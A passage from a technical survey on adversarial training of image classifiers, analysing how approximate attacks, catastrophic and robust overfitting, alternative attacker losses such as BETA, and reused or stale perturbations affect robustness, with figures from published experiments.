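| Updates | θ₁ | θ₂ | Loss at the attack's output, F | Worst-case loss, φ |
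|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 1.89 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1.47 | 0.00 | 1.48 |

At the start of training, the attack finds the worst perturbation, δ = 1. As θ₁ shrinks, the loss flattens out around δ = 0 and the attack barely moves. The training loss falls to zero, but an adversary that chose δ = 1 would still get a loss of 1.48. Training halves the worst-case loss and then stalls, even though lowering θ₂ would reduce it further. The value at which θ₂ stops also depends on the learning rate. Starting the attack at δ = 0.5 would solve the problem here, because one step from there reaches the edge.

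F can also rise while the learner improves, which makes the training curve misleading. At θ = (1, −2), the loss is δ − 2δ², as before, and the attack overshoots to δ = 1. One update with η = 0.1 raises F from −1 to −0.89 while φ falls from 0.125 to 0.096.

With attacks that use only the sign of the gradient, the dropped term is zero at almost every θ, so the update is the true gradient of F. But F jumps whenever a sign flips, and the gradient doesn't reflect these jumps. In FGSM, the sign of a pixel's perturbation flips when the loss gradient for that pixel passes through zero at the clean image. The flip hardly changes the loss if the loss is close to linear, because that pixel's gradient is then near zero throughout the perturbation set, but the jump can be large if the loss is strongly curved.

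### How much error training tolerates

An approximate attack can still give the learner a descent direction for φ. Suppose that the maximizer δ* is unique, that the attack misses it by a distance e, and that ∂L/∂θ changes by at most ℓ times the distance δ moves. (This makes ∂L/∂θ ℓ-Lipschitz in δ.) Write v for the gradient of φ, which is ∂L/∂θ at δ*, and v̂ for the gradient at the attack's output. The two differ by at most ℓe, so along −v̂ the slope of φ is

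−v · v̂ ≤ −‖v‖² + ‖v‖ℓe = −‖v‖(‖v‖ − ℓe)

This is negative as long as ‖v‖ is greater than ℓe. A small enough step is therefore guaranteed to lower φ while φ's gradient is large compared with the attack's error, but not once the gradient's norm shrinks to ℓe. Training may still lower φ after that, as it did in the table.

The 100,000 restarts showed that perturbations with nearly equal losses can lie far apart, so an attack can come close to the maximum loss without coming close to the maximizer. Mądry and colleagues instead justify the updates by arguing that if PGD finds a local maximum, that point is the best response within some smaller region, and Danskin's theorem applies there. This supports each update on its own, but the region depends on where the attack started and can change as θ changes, so successive updates may be lowering the maxima over different sets.

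Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure of attack quality that a program can compute, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). With g now the gradient at the perturbation δ that the attack has reached, it is

c = ε‖g‖₁ − δ · g

The FOSC value c is the most that the adversary could still gain by moving within the perturbation set if the loss were linear from the attack's current point. It is zero at a local maximum. If the loss is strongly concave in δ, with constant μ as before, the attack is at most √(c/μ) from the maximizer, so a small FOSC value guarantees a small e.

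Their convergence theorem, which relies on that assumption, bounds the average squared gradient of φ over T updates by a term that shrinks like 1/√T plus 2ℓ²c/μ, where c is the largest FOSC the program allows. More training shrinks only the first term. Strong concavity is hard to reconcile with the many separate maxima that Mądry and colleagues found, and without it an attack can have a low FOSC and still be weak. At the end of the table above, the attack is near δ = 0, where the FOSC is close to zero but the loss is nearly the lowest in the perturbation set. *Auto-ART* (2026), a robustness-testing tool, sensibly pairs a FOSC threshold with a comparison of attacks that use the model's gradients and attacks that do not.

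FOSC was a better practical guide to robustness than the loss. When Wang and colleagues varied the PGD step size, the losses at the end of training were almost identical, but the runs with lower FOSC produced more robust networks. This weakens the case for treating a falling training loss as evidence of robustness.

They also found that strong attacks early in training could do harm. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs (passes through the training data) improved the final network. Their full method stops each attack once its FOSC falls below a threshold that falls gradually from 0.5 to zero. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, this method reached 48.7% accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. The threshold changes for most of training, and during that time the same θ gets a different loss at different epochs. The training objective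 is therefore not fixed, and this seems to improve the results.

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) avoid assuming concavity. They study two-layer networks of any width on linearly separable data with margin γ, where the adversary can move an input up to a distance r < γ. The adversary maximizes a modified loss, which lets them prove that PGD finds a nearly optimal attack whenever some perturbation fools the network by a clear margin. They then prove that training reaches a low target robust error in a number of updates proportional to 1/(γ − r)².

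One step of Mianjy and Arora's proof requires only that the attack stay within the perturbation set. The separating boundary classifies every allowed perturbation correctly, with a margin of at least γ − r, so each update can push the network towards that boundary whichever perturbation the adversary picks. It therefore ends up doing well on the attacks it sees in training. The quality of PGD matters only later in the proof, for showing that the learner also does well on other allowed attacks. The argument resembles the one for convex losses, where steps that raised φ could still bring the learner nearer to a good solution. However, the data in their proof are very easy, and they note that a linear classifier would be enough for them.

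### Catastrophic overfitting

The dangerous case is an attack that starts out accurate and stops working during training. While trying to make one-step training work, Wong and colleagues found that the accuracy of a network trained against a low-compute attack can suddenly drop to 0% under PGD, even on the training images. They named this catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, plain FGSM training gave 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. Starting FGSM from a random point raised PGD accuracy to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 brought it back to zero.

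Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one collapse during training. For about 22 epochs, FGSM was an excellent substitute for PGD, and the average PGD loss never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%. Then, within a single epoch, F dropped sharply and φ rose sharply, as accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% and accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%.

Gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the input gradients at an image and at a random point within ε of it, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch. FGSM extrapolates from the gradient at one point, which by then was almost useless for predicting the gradient elsewhere in the perturbation set. A new network starts with well-aligned gradients, which explains why FGSM works at first.

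The learner defeats its adversary in this sense without anticipating how the attack will respond, because its update ignores that response. It only has to fit the perturbations FGSM produces. In a tiny network with four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the failure to a single filter that had become an edge detector and amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero brought gradient alignment back up from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify such filters in deep networks, and *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) still described the mechanism as inadequately explained after several more remedies had appeared.

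Researchers have disagreed about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that training had to cover the whole perturbation set, which plain FGSM fails to do because it always moves each pixel by the full ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD perturbations to the full ε as well. The resulting network kept 50.64% accuracy, against 50.48% for normal PGD training, so coverage is not essential. They argue instead that a random start helps by making the average perturbation shorter, because the linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations. With early stopping in both cases, shortening the plain FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 worked about as well as a random start (45.35% against 45.60%).

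*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the key is recovering from a collapse. When training omitted the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever overfitting appeared, the network collapsed repeatedly but recovered each time. The two explanations are compatible, because a shorter step can postpone the collapse and a better attack can reverse it. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise finds that a random start only delays the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

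Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the learner's loss when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point point in different directions. This keeps the loss close enough to linear for FGSM to remain a good attack, so it improves the approximate best response by changing the learner. GradAlign prevented the collapse even at ε = 16/255, but required about three times as much computation as FGSM training. It did not prevent robust overfitting, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes as a drop in test robustness after the first cut in the learning rate.

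Training with two PGD steps also collapsed, though only at larger values of ε. When training doesn't collapse, a stronger attack still helps. With the same small network and training shortcuts, Wong and colleagues got 50.69% robust accuracy from seven-step PGD training, 4.6 points more than from their best one-step version.

### Masked gradients and newer methods

Catastrophic overfitting is a severe form of gradient masking, in which an attack that follows a network's gradients misses nearby adversarial examples. One check for masking is to remove the limit on the perturbation's size. An adversary that can turn any image into any other should reduce accuracy to zero, but *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a network for reading ballot marks that kept 16% accuracy under such an attack. The attack had failed, so its results at smaller limits could not show that the network was robust.

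Another check is to attack without gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses SPSA, which estimates the slope from the loss at randomly chosen nearby points. If SPSA beats PGD, the gradients are probably misleading. PGD was the stronger attack for nearly all the models tested, but one type of model with a Laplace kernel showed gradient masking. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the gradients are reliable, because the experiments used 16 samples for most slope estimates, far fewer than an image has pixels.

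PGD training is still the usual starting point for new methods. *Robust Alignment* (2026) builds directly on it and reports a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than nine earlier methods on CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs. Researchers also continue to develop attacks that need less compute, and *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) extends this work to adversaries that change only a few pixels.

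Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, eliminate the inner search. A ReLU network acts as a single affine map, a linear map plus a constant, wherever the same units stay active. They use an ordinary forward pass to compute a few input directions in which the network is especially sensitive, and they penalize its response along them. These directions seem to account for much of the attack's success. Removing them from adversarial perturbations cut the success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%.

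Training can minimize the loss plus a penalty instead of running an attack, which removes the risk that the attack misses the maximizer. The penalty takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. On MNIST, the only dataset tested, training with the penalty matched 40-step PGD training for perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 1.2% of the image's norm. It fell behind for larger perturbations, where the network no longer acts like a single affine map.

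## Attackers that maximize a different loss from the learner's

The attackers described so far try to raise the same loss that the learner lowers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, 2026) still introduces adversarial training in this form, but many methods give the two sides different losses. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI systems to design machine-learning methods, includes a method by GPT-5.4 whose attack maximizes one mixture of losses while the learner minimizes another. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives attacking and defending language models separate rewards. Even if an attacker like this responds perfectly at every step, the learner may still end up raising its own loss.

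### Best responses to another payoff

Let U(θ, δ) be the attacker's payoff and δ_U(θ) the perturbation that maximizes it. The attacker has no memory, so the learner's loss is still a fixed function of θ, F(θ) = L(θ, δ_U(θ)). Its gradient includes an indirect term from the attacker's reaction, (∂L/∂δ) · (dδ_U/dθ), which ordinary training ignores. By Danskin's theorem, ignoring this term is harmless when U = L and the best response is unique. With any other U, L may still have a slope with respect to δ at δ_U(θ), so the omitted term may not be zero.

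For example, let θ and δ be single numbers, with no limit on δ, and let

U = θδ − δ²/2 and L = θ²/2 − δ²

The attacker's best response is δ = θ, so F = −θ²/2. The learner holds δ fixed, gets ∂L/∂θ = θ, and steps towards zero, where F is highest. The indirect term it leaves out is −2θ, so the full gradient is −θ, which points the opposite way. With θ = 1 at the start and a learning rate of 0.1, the first update raises F from −0.5 to −0.405, and every later update raises it further.

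These updates do lower a different fixed function, θ²/2, which equals the worst-case loss φ here because an attacker that maximized L would play δ = 0. The learner therefore becomes more robust while its training loss rises. This result depends on a special feature of the example, which is that θ and δ enter L separately, so the learner gets the same gradient whatever the attacker does.

Knowing that an adversary is a best response tells us very little unless we also know its payoff, because any rule r(θ) is the exact best response under the payoff −(δ − r(θ))². This includes the earlier toy adversary that always played (θ + 1)/2. Ties also cause more trouble than before, because two perturbations that tie under U can have different values of L. F can therefore jump as θ crosses a tie, whereas φ only has a corner there.

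### Why a cross-entropy attack can miss

People usually want a robust classifier to have a low classification error, which is the fraction of images it gets wrong. Gradient steps can't minimize this error directly because it is flat almost everywhere and jumps when an answer changes. Training therefore uses a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

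Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that replacing classification error with cross-entropy suits the learner but not the attacker. Up to a constant factor, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error. A learner that makes the bound small also makes the error small, but an attacker can raise the bound without causing any errors.

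Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, illustrates this with a picture of a dog and four classes: dog, cat, frog and clown. One perturbation gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.51, 0 and 0, so the network misclassifies the picture as a cat, with a cross-entropy of 0.71. Another gives 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, so the network still classifies it as a dog, but the cross-entropy is 1.35. An attacker that maximizes cross-entropy therefore picks the second perturbation, which doesn't cause an error.

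The perturbation with the highest cross-entropy can miss an available error only if it leaves p between 1/K and 1/2, where K is the number of classes. If it leaves p below 1/K, the network is already wrong, and if it leaves p above 1/2, so does every other allowed perturbation, so there is no error to find. This range is empty for two classes and runs from 10% to 50% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

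More attack steps would not fix this. Robey and colleagues also give a linear classifier with three classes, whose scores for an input (x₁, x₂) are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker can move the input by a distance of up to 0.8. Both attacks below maximize their objectives exactly.

| Attacker maximizes | Perturbation | Scores | Cross-entropy | Answer |
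|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Correct |
| Best wrong score minus correct score | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Wrong |

The cross-entropy attack lowers the correct class's score as far as it can, but both wrong classes still score slightly below it. The other attack concentrates on one wrong class and makes it outscore the correct one.

### BETA and the two-level problem

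Robey and colleagues turn the second approach into an attack called BETA, for "best targeted attack". The margin of a wrong class is its score minus the correct class's score. BETA runs a separate projected gradient attack for each wrong class to increase that class's margin, then keeps the perturbation that produced the largest margin.

If the largest possible margin is positive, the perturbation that attains it makes the network misclassify the input. Otherwise, no allowed perturbation does. This result is exact, but it assumes that the attack finds the true maximum, which BETA's gradient steps can miss on a deep network, just as PGD's can.

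During BETA training the learner still minimizes cross-entropy, which gives a problem with two levels:

minimize over θ the average of L(θ, δ*), where δ* maximizes the largest margin

This is bilevel optimization, in which the outer problem's loss depends on the solution to an inner problem with its own objective. Mianjy and Arora also use two levels, and their attacker maximizes a lower bound on the classification error. They consider only two classes, where this bound and the cross-entropy both rise with the margin. The same perturbation therefore maximizes both, so using the bound helps only by making that perturbation easier to find with gradient steps.

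A learner that brings the worst-case cross-entropy loss φ close to zero must be robust, so Robey and colleagues go too far in claiming that training on cross-entropy attacks guarantees no improvement in robustness. Whenever some allowed perturbation fools the network, the cross-entropy there is at least log 2, or about 0.69, so φ is at least 0.69 times the worst-case error rate. BETA's F satisfies the same bound and is never larger than φ, so BETA gives a tighter guarantee of the same kind. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) also shows that convex substitute losses cause no problem if the classifier's decision threshold is chosen well.

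BETA training also doesn't follow the exact gradient of F. The algorithm finds the perturbation first and then differentiates the cross-entropy with that perturbation held fixed, which drops the indirect term. With a limit of ε per pixel, the error may be small, because only pixels strictly inside their limits contribute to that term. F can still jump when a different wrong class becomes the easiest target.

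The evidence for BETA as a test of robustness is strong. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, a 30-step BETA attack came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack and was about five times faster on average. An existing attack that also targets one wrong class at a time matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine models with the same number of steps, so the benefit seems to come from targeting each wrong class rather than from anything specific to BETA.

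### Robust overfitting

Robey and colleagues also use their theory to explain robust overfitting, in which a network keeps getting more robust on its training images while becoming less robust on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter found large robust overfitting effects on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). The training attack still works, unlike in catastrophic overfitting, but the robustness the network learns from it does not carry over to new images. No remedy that Rice and colleagues tried did significantly better on its own than stopping training early.

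Robey and colleagues attribute the problem to an attacker that maximizes the wrong loss. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, with the last. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Training attack | Accuracy under 10-step PGD, best → last | Under 10-step BETA | Under APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.74% → 39.90% | 43.64% → 40.21% | 44.36% → 42.62% |
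| BETA, 10 steps | 45.67% → 45.39% | 44.54% → 44.36% | 44.32% → 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.96% → 48.67% | 46.91% → 45.90% | 45.27% → 45.25% |

With BETA training, robustness hardly declines under any of the attacks. But PGD training stopped at its best checkpoint gives about the same robustness as ten-step BETA training. BETA also needs nine separate attacks per image on CIFAR-10, and would need 99 on CIFAR-100, so ten steps of BETA take far more computation than ten steps of PGD.

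Some of the results are also unexpected. The last PGD-trained network loses 6.8 points under PGD but only 1.7 under APGD, which should be the stronger attack. BETA finds slightly fewer errors in that network than PGD does, although PGD is supposed to be the misdirected attack.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, instead attribute robust overfitting to reducing the learning rate. They saw no robust overfitting when they never reduced the rate, and it began immediately whenever they reduced it. Their attacker maximized cross-entropy in both cases, so a cross-entropy attack cannot cause robust overfitting by itself.

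They think smaller steps let the learner memorize the patterns the attacker adds to training images. To test this, they saved adversarial examples that had fooled the network at epoch 60 and tested the network on them again after epoch 150. Without a cut in the learning rate, the network classified fewer than 25% of them correctly. With a cut, it classified most of them correctly, but it had become less robust on test images.

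Their remedy, ReBAT, leaves the attacker's loss alone. It cuts the learning rate less sharply and penalizes the learner for disagreeing with a running average of its own earlier parameters. Under 20-step PGD, accuracy went from 56.36% at the best checkpoint to 56.12% at the last, so changing the attacker's payoff is not necessary either. (ReBAT has no fixed objective, because the penalty depends on the stored average as well as on the current θ.)

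Wang, Li and colleagues also got much better results from ordinary PGD training. Their network, which had a similar architecture, reached 52.51% accuracy under 20-step PGD and then fell to 46.20%. Even the final figure is higher than the 45.39% for ten-step BETA training, which was measured under a shorter attack. Robey and colleagues probably tuned their PGD baseline badly, which makes BETA look better than it should.

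BETA training may still prevent robust overfitting, but the reason may instead be that BETA searches much harder than a single PGD run. Wang, Li and colleagues found that strengthening the attack after the learning-rate cut also reduced robust overfitting. A fairer comparison would give PGD nine attempts per image.

Some other explanations do not involve the attacker's loss. Gonçalves cites work that identifies hard labels, which put all the probability on one class, as a cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) points to features shared by several classes, which help robustness on new images. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that large networks can fit their adversarial training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data, if the classes are well separated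 and the perturbations are not too large. Their proof constructs such networks but does not show that training would find them.

### Keeping the indirect term

The learner can instead try to account for how the attack will move. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, start from one-step training with a random starting point z. They show that its attack is the exact solution to a different problem:

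maximize over allowed δ: s · (δ − z) − (λ/2)‖δ − z‖²

where s is the sign of the loss gradient at z and 1/λ is the attack's step size. As with other sign-based attacks, the indirect term is zero at almost every θ.

Their method, Fast-BAT, replaces the sign with the gradient g itself. The attack moves to z + g/λ and projects back into the perturbation set, so the perturbation now changes smoothly with θ. The learner's update becomes, in essence,

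θ ← θ − α₁ · ∂L/∂θ − (α₂/λ) · [the sum of (∂L/∂δᵢ) · (∂gᵢ/∂θ) over pixels i strictly inside their limits]

Robey and colleagues object that this is not a true two-level problem, because a random z changes the inner problem at every step. But the average over z would still be a fixed function of θ.

Zhang and colleagues' equations imply that when both sides share the same loss, the indirect term is zero for an exact maximizer, even when δ is at its limits. This agrees with Danskin's theorem but contradicts their claim that limits on δ keep the term nonzero. Fast-BAT has an indirect term because its attack maximizes a linear approximation with a penalty rather than L.

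The update would approximate the gradient of F if α₁ equaled α₂ and z were fixed. But in the experiments, α₂ was only about 1% of α₁ at ε = 16/255 and about 0.5% at ε = 8/255. z also usually came from a gradient step, so it depended on θ, and the formula omits that dependence. Fast-BAT therefore keeps only a small part of the indirect term.

These are the CIFAR-10 results, with the same ε in training and testing:

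| Training | AutoAttack accuracy, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack accuracy, ε = 16/255 | Minutes for 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 41.87% | 12.49% | 7.7 |
| GradAlign | 43.24% | 17.97% | 25.1 |
| Fast-BAT | 45.19% | 18.79% | 20.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 47.05% | 22.99% | 121.5 |

Fast-BAT takes 2.7 times as long as one-step training and closes more than half of the gap to seven-step PGD. The comparison with PGD probably exaggerates the time saved, because seven-step training took 16 times as long as one-step training here but needs only about four times as many gradient computations. Fast-BAT avoids some second derivatives by treating the loss as locally linear in δ. Computing them raised accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack only from 48.83% to 49.13% at ε = 8/255, and made each epoch about a third slower.

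It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the indirect term. Zhang and colleagues tried four values of α₂, but not zero, and three of the accuracies are identical to those from their test of different attack step sizes, which suggests that both settings changed together. The attack itself clearly matters, because replacing the usual z with uniform random noise at ε = 16/255 cut accuracy under PGD from 27.69% to 21.25%.

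## Perturbations reused or left stale between updates

All the attackers described so far compute a new perturbation before every learner update. A program can instead keep one perturbation for several updates, or start each attack from the previous perturbation. The adversary still has no network of its own, but its perturbation now depends on the learner's earlier parameters.

The payoff from Cevher's counterexample, L = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, also shows how a delay in updating δ can keep θ from settling near zero. The worst-case loss is |θ|, and the best response is 1 or −1, whichever has the same sign as θ. Suppose each learner step has size 0.01. If the program recomputes δ at every step, θ moves towards zero and then stays within 0.01 of it. If it recomputes δ only every 100 steps, a learner that starts at θ = 0 with δ = 1 reaches θ = −1 before δ switches to −1. The next 100 steps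 bring θ back to zero, and the cycle can begin again.

On the way out, the training loss falls from 0 to −1 while the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 1. The updates also don't descend any single function of θ, because at θ = −0.5 they decrease θ on the way out and increase it on the way back.

A delay does less harm if the best response changes gradually. When the inner problem is strongly concave, the best response moves at most K/μ times as far as θ, where μ is again the curvature in δ and K is the fastest rate at which ∂L/∂θ changes with δ. If θ has moved a distance D since the last attack, the gradient computed with the old perturbation differs from the true gradient of φ by at most K²D/μ. The update is still a descent direction as long as the true gradient is longer than that. The bound depends on how far the learner has moved, so a hundred tiny steps can do less harm than two big ones.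 It does not apply to the payoff θδ, which has no curvature in δ, and there the best response jumps from one end of the range to the other.

### Retraining fully against each attack

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study the extreme case of this delay, in which the learner trains to the optimum against one perturbation before the adversary responds again.

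The learner is a linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x. The labels are y = ±1, the features are independent given the label, and feature i has an average value of yμᵢ. The loss is

the average of max(0, 1 − y w·(x + δ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where the second term penalizes large weights. The adversary can move each feature by up to ε. A feature is weak if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the adversary can then cancel or reverse its average relation to the label.

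Suppose a weak feature has μ = 0.01, and let ε = 0.02. If the feature's weight is positive, the exact worst-case perturbation shifts its average from 0.01y to −0.01y, and the best weight for the shifted data is negative. If the weight is negative, the perturbation shifts the average from 0.01y to 0.03y, and the best weight is positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that no weak feature can have a weight of the same sign in two consecutive rounds.

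That alone would allow the weights to settle at zero. The paper therefore also proves that, with enough weak features and a large enough λ, these features always hold a minimum share of the total weight and the total cannot shrink to zero, so the weights never converge.

The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium. The adversary shifts each weak feature just enough to make its average zero, and the learner gives the feature no weight. Since the learner ignores the feature, all perturbations of it are equally good responses for the adversary. But most of them would leave the feature informative, and a learner retrained on them would start using it again. All equilibria have the same classifier, with zero weight on every weak feature.

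Training can also reach zero weights without searching for an equilibrium. As with logistic regression, the worst-case loss has a closed form:

the average of max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε‖w‖₁) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Balcan and colleagues prove that minimizing this function gives every weak feature zero weight. The adversary is still an exact best response, but its perturbation now changes with w throughout the minimization.

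They compared the two methods on synthetic data with one strong feature, which matches the label 70% of the time, and 2,000 weak ones with the values of μ and ε used above. Alternating retraining gave 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% robust accuracy. Minimizing the closed form gave 70% on both, which is what the strong feature can achieve alone. (These settings do not satisfy the sufficient condition in the theorem, so the failure extends beyond the cases the proof covers.)

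They also trained linear classifiers to tell MNIST digits 0 and 1 apart, with ε = 64/255 and five gradient steps per round. By the tenth round, the closed-form method had about 80% robust accuracy and the alternating method about 20%. The alternating method's weights also kept changing, by almost three times as much per round as the closed-form method's.

The most informative experiment varied the number of gradient steps between attacks. With one step, the alternating and closed-form methods had similar robust accuracy, as Danskin's theorem predicts, because each step then uses a newly computed perturbation. A second step reduced the alternating method's accuracy by about 10 points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20 points. The closed-form method improved slightly with more steps.

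Standard PGD training recomputes the attack before every gradient step, so it corresponds to the case where Balcan and colleagues found little difference. Their non-convergence result applies to training too long on old perturbations, not to best-response adversaries in general. Wang, Li and colleagues see a resemblance to robust overfitting, since in both cases the learner fits features that will not withstand an attack, but they note that this kind of theory covers only toy models.

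### When repeated retraining converges

The same alternation occurs when a bank retrains a credit model on applicants who have adapted to the previous version. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that change the data they are meant to predict. In repeated retraining, each new model minimizes the loss on the data that the previous model produced. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

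They give a condition under which retraining converges. Suppose the loss is strongly convex in θ with constant γ, its gradient changes at most β times as fast as θ or the data, and the data move at most s times as far as θ. Two models a distance d apart then produce data that differ by at most sd, so the gradients differ by at most βsd and the retrained models by at most βsd/γ. If s is less than γ/β, every round brings the two models closer, and retraining converges to a unique stable model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, still gives this condition and warns that convergence is not guaranteed if any assumption fails.

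The game studied by Balcan and colleagues does not meet this condition. The penalty on weights makes the learner's loss strongly convex, but the worst-case perturbation depends on the signs of the weights. It jumps when a weight crosses zero, so no finite s satisfies the condition.

If the loss is not strongly convex, retraining can cycle even when the data react only weakly to the learner. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that is almost the payoff θδ. The learner chooses θ between −1 and 1, the loss is βδθ, and the data respond with δ = sθ. From any start other than zero, full retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small s is. A single gradient step per round instead multiplies θ by 1 − ηβs, so θ shrinks steadily to zero if η is small. However, their general guarantee for single steps requires a smaller s than their guarantee for full retraining does, so it does not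 explain this advantage.

Convergence can also lead somewhere bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which s lies between γ/2β and γ/β, so retraining converges, but the stable model has the highest possible loss once the reaction of the data is included. An exact worst-case adversary rules this out. If θ* is stable and δ* is the worst perturbation for it, then for any other θ,

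φ(θ*) = L(θ*, δ*) ≤ L(θ, δ*) ≤ φ(θ)

Full retraining against exact attacks can therefore fail to settle, but if it reaches a stable model, that model minimizes the worst-case loss.

Including older data can help repeated retraining converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves convergence for a wider range of problems when each model trains on data from the last two rounds rather than only the latest. The guarantee is strongest with two rounds, and with more than five it is weaker than with one. Some training methods for language models similarly mix new attacks with old ones. *DACE* (2026), for example, takes old prompts from a stored archive.

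### Conflicts between training batches

In *AT-Field*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) look for cycles in deep networks, where features are not independent and the worst perturbation has no closed form. They treat the training examples as players in a game. Examples in the same batch share a loss, which a gradient step lowers for all of them. Examples in different batches may conflict, because a step that lowers the loss on one batch can raise it on the next, and the next batch's step can then undo the first.

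They argue that this happens when two examples look alike to the network but have different labels. Adversarial training makes such pairs more common, because an attacked picture of a dog may have nearly the same internal features as a clean picture of a cat. AT-Field finds the most similar clean image for each adversarial example and adds that image's loss to the same update, with a weight of 0.1. To save time, it refreshes its stored features of the clean images only every 100 steps.

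On CIFAR-10, adding AT-Field to TDAT, an existing one-step method, raised clean accuracy from 82.25% to 83.07% and AutoAttack accuracy from 48.33% to 48.58%. At the last checkpoint, AutoAttack accuracy was 48.36%, almost the same as without AT-Field. Choosing the clean images at random removed the benefit, which suggests that the matching matters. AT-Field increases the computation needed for training by 20–50%.

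The theory is less convincing than the matching experiment. Xu and colleagues derive the conflict from a linear approximation over a single step, and their main experiments measure accuracy rather than cycles. Conflicting batches are also common in ordinary training, where the loss on each batch is one term in the same average. The steps jitter around a minimum of that average, and a smaller learning rate reduces the jitter. If the perturbations are fresh, conflicts between batches do not by themselves make the objective change.

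### Starting from the last perturbation

Some methods reuse perturbations on purpose, to save computation. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, start from the fact that one backward pass through a network can give the gradients for both θ and δ. Their program works as follows:

1. Compute both gradients for the current batch at the current θ and δ.
2. Take a gradient step that lowers the loss in θ.
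3. Move each pixel's perturbation by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the limit.
4. Repeat on the same batch until it has had m updates, then pass δ on to the next batch.

The program also divides the number of epochs by m, so the total number of updates is the same as in ordinary training. With m = 8, a CIFAR-10 network had 46.82% accuracy under 20-step PGD after 785 minutes of training. Seven-step PGD training gave 45.84% and took 5,418 minutes. Clean accuracy fell as m increased, from 91.45% at m = 2 to 83.94% at m = 10.

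*Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses this method and presents it as a way to implement the min-max problem. Strictly, the loss at a given θ depends on the stored δ, and so on the earlier course of training. But this dependence fades quickly, because each step has size ε and a pixel therefore reaches its limit after at most two steps in the same direction, wherever it started. On the payoff θδ, this rule keeps θ within 0.02 of zero, compared with 0.01 for a fresh best response. On images, little of the previous batch's perturbation is likely to remain after the first few of eight updates.

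Wong and colleagues doubted that a perturbation made for one batch of images would be a sensible starting point for another. When they tested this with one-step training, starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.37% robust accuracy, 1.6 points less than a random start. Starting from a zero perturbation had caused catastrophic overfitting, so starting away from the clean image helped, but reusing the previous batch's perturbation added no further benefit.

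Carrying a perturbation over makes more sense if it is reused on the same image. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduce ATTA, which stores a perturbation for every training image and continues from it in the next epoch. To check that the stored perturbations would still work, they attacked a network with adversarial examples made for its versions from the previous three epochs. The ratios of the error rates and losses on the old and new versions were all above 0.93, where 1 means no difference. On CIFAR-10, one attack step per epoch, accumulated over ten epochs, reached the same loss as a fresh 12-step PGD attack.

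Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learn from the Past*, looked at transfer in the other direction. They showed a picture of a horse with a perturbation made for the current network, which disturbed an earlier version of the network less. One picture is much weaker evidence than the transfer ratios, but it suggests that some of an attack's strength is specific to the version it was made for.

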